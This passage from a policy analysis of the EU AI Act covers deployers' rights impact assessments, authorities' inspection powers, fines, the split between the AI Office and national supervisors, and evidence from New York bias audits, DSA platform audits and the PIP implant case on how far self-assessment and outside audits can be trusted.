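Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how their use of an Annex III system could affect people's rights. This duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except when they use AI in critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A ministry that uses the CV tool must therefore do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool does not have to, even if it rejects far more people.

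The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system. Like the assessment police need for live facial recognition, it covers the planned use, the people affected, the possible harm, human oversight and the response if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

Article 27 does not require the deployer to test the system or consult the people affected. Under the Omnibus, the deployer can refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy the relevant parts, and the AI Office must supply a questionnaire to simplify the work.

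The deployer sends the result to the market surveillance authority but does not need approval or have to wait for a reply. Public authorities publish only a summary of the findings, in the EU database. Banks and insurers do not register their use, so they do not have to publish anything.

According to the abstract of *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, Article 27 sets a minimum that national authorities may exceed, while providers' duties are fully harmonised. If that is right, a government could require its ministries to publish whole assessments or have them approved, but could not demand a longer technical file from the company selling the system.

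### What authorities can demand

Article 74 applies the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems in every risk category. Authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without warning and obtain products under a cover identity. For example, an inspector could open an account with a companion chatbot under another name and ask it whether it is human.

For high-risk systems, the authority also gets full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

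An authority may learn little from the CV tool's source code, because the language model that scores the applicants belongs to another company. If an authority cannot get the information it needs about a general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply the information that the Office considers relevant.

If an authority finds that a dangerous system breaches the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the other countries must restrict the system too.

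Authorities can use these powers even on a system that has completed its conformity assessment. Under Article 82, they can require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still puts people at risk. The Act has almost no rules for minimal-risk systems, so an authority could ask an insurer for documents about its car insurance pricing tool but would have little to enforce.

### Fines

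Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a page on a site that reproduces the amended Act, lists the maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of companies, including the high-risk and transparency rules | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |
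| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. A company with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of up to €3 million for breaking the high-risk rules and up to €35 million for a prohibited practice.

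Article 99(4), which lists the breaches subject to the €15 million limit, does not mention the fundamental rights impact assessment. Whether a bank can be fined for skipping the assessment therefore depends on the penalties in national law. Each member state also decides how far its public authorities, which must carry out many of these assessments, can be fined.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

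The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and for AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

National authorities supervise everything else. They also supervise several kinds of system that would otherwise belong to the first group: products covered by Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

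The wording of this last exception is unclear. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but that paragraph concerns only financial institutions. If the condition also applied to the police and border authorities, the exception would never cover them. The more sensible reading is that the condition limits only the exception for financial institutions. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, says the exception covers systems "used by" these bodies, whereas the Act says "provided by". The difference matters when a model developer sells its own system to the police, because the police then use the system but do not provide it.

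Two similar products can have different supervisors. If a large AI developer sells a CV ranker built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer, but if another company builds a ranker on the same model, a national authority supervises that company. National authorities also supervise the employers that use either product, unless an employer belongs to the developer's group.

The AI Office can enter business premises, seal records, order a company to keep data and appoint outside experts. It can accept a company's commitments and make them binding. To enforce its decisions, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €10 billion. It can also fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including those not listed in Article 99(4). A company supervised by the AI Office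 could therefore face an EU fine for neglecting AI literacy, while for other companies the penalty depends on national law.

The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, with the names of the companies and any penalties. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

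### Are the national authorities ready?

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had not announced theirs and 21 had not submitted an implementing law, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. The study found several causes, including disputes over powers in France, slow legislation in Luxembourg and an early election in Germany.

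Those figures are more than a year old, and there appears to be no reliable count of how many authorities are operating in December 2026. The problem persisted in July, when the European Parliament and Council cited the late establishment of national authorities as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. Designated authorities also need staff who can both test a model and read its documentation.

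Most countries that had published plans gave the work to several existing bodies. The Act requires some of this division. The authority for medical devices normally supervises the AI in them, and a data protection authority or a similarly independent body supervises police and border systems. A financial supervisor checks a bank's credit-scoring system but not its recruitment software, which has no direct connection with financial services. The bank may therefore deal with two authorities that interpret the same articles differently.

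Publicly reported enforcement has so far mainly involved the Commission requesting information from model developers and, under the Digital Services Act, from companies that may help people find nudification apps. No authority can have investigated a breach of the high-risk requirements, because they do not apply yet.

### What outsiders can see and do

Most entries in the EU database for Annex III systems will be public. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and the responsible national authorities can read. These entries omit the description of the system's logic and the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment, so even the authorities have to request those separately. Information about tests in real conditions is also not public unless the provider agrees.

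Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority (Eduverse, *Remedies and penalties*). The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a trade union or a journalist can complain. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not give the complainant a right to an investigation or a decision.

**Explanations.** Article 86 gives people a right to have a deployer explain a decision it made using an Annex III system, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure is again an exception. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that the tool ranked her 37th out of 80 and that recruiters read only the first ten CVs. That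 would show her how much the ranking mattered, but not whether the tool makes more mistakes with women than with men. If the tool is covered by the grace period for older systems, she may have no right to an explanation under the Act.

**Equality bodies and other rights authorities.** An equality body can get more information than the applicant can. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights can obtain documentation required by the Act if they need it for their work. An equality body could use the provider's test results to check whether the tool had rejected qualified women more often than qualified men. If the documents are not enough, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

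Under the Omnibus, these bodies now request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company where necessary. This could help a small equality body that has never dealt with a software company, but it makes the body dependent on another authority that may be short of staff. The authority must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. Rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to go to the company directly.

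### Should conformity files be secret?

The Act does not require providers to publish their technical documentation, and Article 78 obliges authorities and notified bodies to protect the trade secrets and source code they see. If complete files were public, a competitor could copy years of work from them. Applicants who knew the CV tool's prompts could write their CVs to suit them, and a list of attacks that had succeeded in testing would help anyone who wanted to manipulate the ranking. A company that expected its risk register to become public might describe its problems less candidly, which would make the register less useful to inspectors.

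These arguments justify keeping prompts, code, personal data and known weaknesses confidential, but they are much weaker for basic test results. The number of applicants in a test and the share of qualified women the tool rejected reveal little about how it works, but they would help employers compare products and help researchers spot implausible claims.

Some results will become public anyway, because the database entry for an ordinary Annex III system includes the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy. The instructions must include results for particular groups only "when appropriate". Requiring these results and the size of the test for all recruitment tools would give applicants the most relevant figures and keep the rest of the file confidential.

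The police have a stronger case for keeping their operations secret, since a suspect who knows where the cameras are can avoid them. But they could keep those locations secret and still publish how often their software mistakes one person for another.

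## How far can self-assessment and outside audit be trusted?

For most Annex III systems, the CE mark is only as reliable as the company's judgement of its own product.

### The case for self-assessment

Recital 125 of the Act gives two reasons for limiting third-party assessment outside regulated products: professional certifiers have mostly worked on product safety, and the risks of AI are of a "different nature". The recital calls the limit appropriate "at least in an initial phase".

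The certifiers' inexperience is a good reason to be careful with them, but not a reason to trust providers, many of whom are just as new to assessing risks to rights. Certifiers also learn by assessing, so excluding them from recruitment software prevents them from gaining experience. Someone who certifies boilers may well be a poor judge of discrimination because the risks are different, but that could equally justify using another kind of assessor, such as the data protection authorities that the Act already uses for some police systems.

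A stronger argument for self-assessment is that the provider knows its product best. The maker of the CV tool knows which tests failed and can repeat one overnight, while an outsider depends on what the company shows them. The other main argument is cost. The Commission published per-system estimates with its 2021 proposal, and a supporting study led by the think tank CEPS estimated the cost of a quality management system.

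| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, per system | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Verifying conformity, per system | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Human oversight by the user, per year | €5,000 to €8,000 |
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000 |
| Maintaining it, per year | €71,400 |

The per-system figures assume an average system costing about €170,000. The CEPS study put the full cost of the requirements, including oversight, at about €29,000 per system for a company that would otherwise do none of the work. The estimate for setting up a quality system also assumes that the company has none. The setup would cost more than one average system, but less than €35,000 per system if the company sold ten.

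The lower cost estimates look optimistic for a tool that needs serious bias testing. If two recruiters each spend ten minutes per application on 1,100 applications, roughly the number needed to detect a gap of 6 percentage points, their time alone costs almost €15,000 at €40 an hour. In recital 2 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council conceded that the burden was heavier than expected, but they blamed delays in standards and national preparations, not the original calculations.

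Providers face most of these costs with or without an outside assessor, because self-assessment requires the same tests and quality system. The estimates therefore support lighter requirements more than they support leaving out the outside assessor, whose fee might be a small part of the total.

### The case against it

The most obvious objection is the conflict of interest. Suppose the CV company discovers a bias problem just before launch, and fixing it would cost €500,000 in lost sales. If the maximum fine is €3 million and the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected fine is at most €60,000. A company that considered only money would fix the problem only if the chance of discovery were above about 17%. Many companies would fix it anyway, out of decency or fear for their reputation, but the procedure does little to catch those that don't.

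When a requirement is vague enough to let a company decide how large a gap in results between men and women is acceptable, the company can choose a limit its product meets and honestly declare that the product conforms. An outside assessor helps only if it is willing to reject that limit.

Manufacturers have assessed many ordinary products themselves for decades, but that record is less reassuring for AI tools that screen CVs, because their faults are harder to notice. Someone who burns their hand on a kettle's handle knows the kettle is faulty and can complain. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection, and the employer sees only the applicants the tool let through, so the market corrects a biased CV tool much more slowly.

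These objections would settle the matter if outside audits reliably did better. Two laws that already require them suggest otherwise.

### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

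For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers that published no audit may have been right that New York City's Local Law 144 didn't apply to them. The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software and only one be covered, and outsiders can't tell which. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. Their sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the 5% publication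 rate may not hold for the whole city.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on 16 interviews with experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This looks worse than the earlier figure, but the two are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. Some of the audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows test data where historical data is insufficient, and in some cases a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

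In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. If the tool also rejected 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate would fall to 30% and the ratio to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28% were below 0.8.

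The measure is also lenient. The CV tool that missed its own thresholds would have a comfortable ratio of 0.93 among qualified applicants, and even a gap of 14 points would give 0.84.

Enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the law's first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. All 32 companies had published an audit, so checking them could not show how many other companies should have published one.

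The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells these audits. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to look for violations that no one had complained about.

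Part of New York's experience applies to the AI Act, which also lets companies decide whether the strict rules apply to them and relies heavily on complaints. But under the Act, a provider that claims an exemption from the high-risk list must register, and authorities can demand its reasons. The Act also puts the main testing duty on the developer, who can obtain the data, while New York puts it on employers, who mostly rent their tools and may not have the access an auditor needs.

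### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, subject to rules on conflicts of interest, expertise and length of relationship (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Many of the audit firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*.

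In the first round, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion in every report except Wikipedia's, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). The share of obligations with a negative conclusion fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the share with a positive conclusion rose from 72% to 79%.

The three work for KPMG, one of the auditors, and see the change as an improvement in compliance, which may be partly right. But these shares and the "positive with comments" conclusions add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. For Facebook, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions because the Commission was investigating them. Holznagel (2025) considers this practice illegitimate in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. It lets an auditor withhold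 its opinion on the duties where a breach is most likely.

X's change of auditor shows how a company can benefit from choosing who audits it. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the second round, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, but other auditors could hardly fail to see that negative conclusions might lose them a client.

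The audits were also weak on method. Holznagel found that EY's reports for Facebook used the text of the law as the audit criterion, supplemented by the company's own definitions. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. An auditor who accepts the company's definition of "timely" can check only whether the company met that definition. In the YouTube report, EY expressly gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms.

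*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors handled three duties concerning algorithms in their audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors stated that its system for telling minors from adults worked "with reasonable accuracy", gave no figures, and reached a positive conclusion. TikTok's auditors were more candid, admitting that they could not establish whether users' choices had altered recommendations throughout the year, and they reached a negative conclusion. The study used only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better evidence.

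Auditors seem to do better where the duty is concrete. In the second round, 43% of reports contained a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about their notice and how to challenge it (KPMG, 2026). Anyone can check whether the message arrived and what it contained. In the first round, only X received a negative opinion on systemic risk, where nobody has settled what counts as enough.

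This matters for Annex VII because a provider also chooses and pays its notified body. The body has more power than a DSA auditor, since it can refuse a certificate that the provider needs, and notified bodies tell each other about refusals. But if "appropriate" accuracy remains undefined, the body may check procedures instead, as the DSA auditors did.

### Breast implants with a valid certificate

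The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP hid the evidence. After reports of ruptures, French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

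Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the notified body, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Schmitt* (C-219/15). In February 2017, the Court held that the medical devices directive then in force imposed no general duty on a notified body to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its duties. The Court also said that the procedure exists to protect patients, but left it to national law whether they can claim damages from the body. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year, while an appeal court in Paris found the same body negligent in 2021.

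One fraud cannot show how often certificates are wrong. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits. Annex VII of the AI Act lets the notified body visit premises and retest systems, but it does not require unannounced audits. *Schmitt* concerned a different law, but a court could well apply the same reasoning to an assessor that ignores reports of false matches.

Swapping the product is even easier with software. The seller of the stadium software could submit one model for assessment and run a cheaper one for customers. An assessor could catch this by sending the same 500 test images through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the results with those from the assessment. The check would take a few hours, and the provider wouldn't need to know when it happens.

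### What makes an audit informative?

A favourable audit is informative only if a bad system would probably have failed it. Suppose 20% of CV-screening tools are seriously biased. If a lenient auditor passes 99% of the sound tools and 95% of the biased ones, about 19% of certified tools are still biased, and buyers have learned almost nothing from the audit. If a strict auditor passes 90% of the sound tools and 20% of the biased ones, that share falls to about 5%.

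An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them. In a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard than auditors under the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their own. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI provider has the same incentive to report favourable results, although discrimination is harder to measure than smoke.

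**Access** means the auditor can test the system in use and see the raw results. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and observing how an algorithm responds to them. For the CV tool, an auditor could submit matched pairs of artificial CVs.

**A fixed criterion** is one that the company cannot choose after seeing the result, or define for itself.

Assessors need to be competent in the kind of thing they assess. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer to accredit Annex VII assessors under EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. Accreditation under EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management system certifiers, does not by itself show that an assessor can judge a technical system.

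Publishing audits lets others check the auditor. Researchers could detect the random test data in New York's audits only because employers had to post them. DSA reports also revealed that Facebook interprets "timely" complaint handling to mean 72 hours. But a duty to publish may lead companies to hide or avoid bad results, as some of the New York auditors' clients did, so it works best when an authority also receives every report directly.

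The table rates the Act's two procedures and a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on these conditions.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | None | Partial: supervised by the state, but usually chosen and paid by the provider | Partial: chosen and paid by the company; supervised only if accredited |
| Access | Good, except to a supplier's model | Good for files and data; the model itself only as a last resort | Limited: procedures and a sample of records |
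| Fixed criterion | Weak: the provider sets most limits | Partial: the body can reject the provider's limits, but has few of its own | Good for management; none for the product's performance |
| Competence | Unchecked | Good: a condition of designation | Partial: management systems, not product testing |
| Publication | Weak: declaration and instructions | Weak: the same, plus the certificate | Weak: usually only the certificate |

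Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because one missing condition can make an audit unreliable even if it meets the other four. PIP's assessor was formally independent and officially designated, but never tested what was in the implants. For a buyer of recruitment software, who cannot get an Annex VII certificate, the most useful addition to the provider's own assessment is probably an independent test of the product with published numbers.

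### Testing the assessors

There is still little direct evidence about assessments under the AI Act. The trials with the Fraunhofer catalogue and TERE4AI covered only three systems in total, and the guidance from Spain's pilot does not show how often assessors reach the right answer.

In a better pilot, ten assessors would examine the same system and file, with 20 faults planted in them, such as a bias test run on the wrong version or a threshold changed after the result. If the average assessor found 14, providers and authorities would know that a typical assessment misses 30% of such faults. The organisers could also give the file to the provider's own staff, without telling them about the faults, to measure how much an outsider adds. No such comparison appears to have been published. It would cost little compared with the systems being assessed and could be finished before December 2027.
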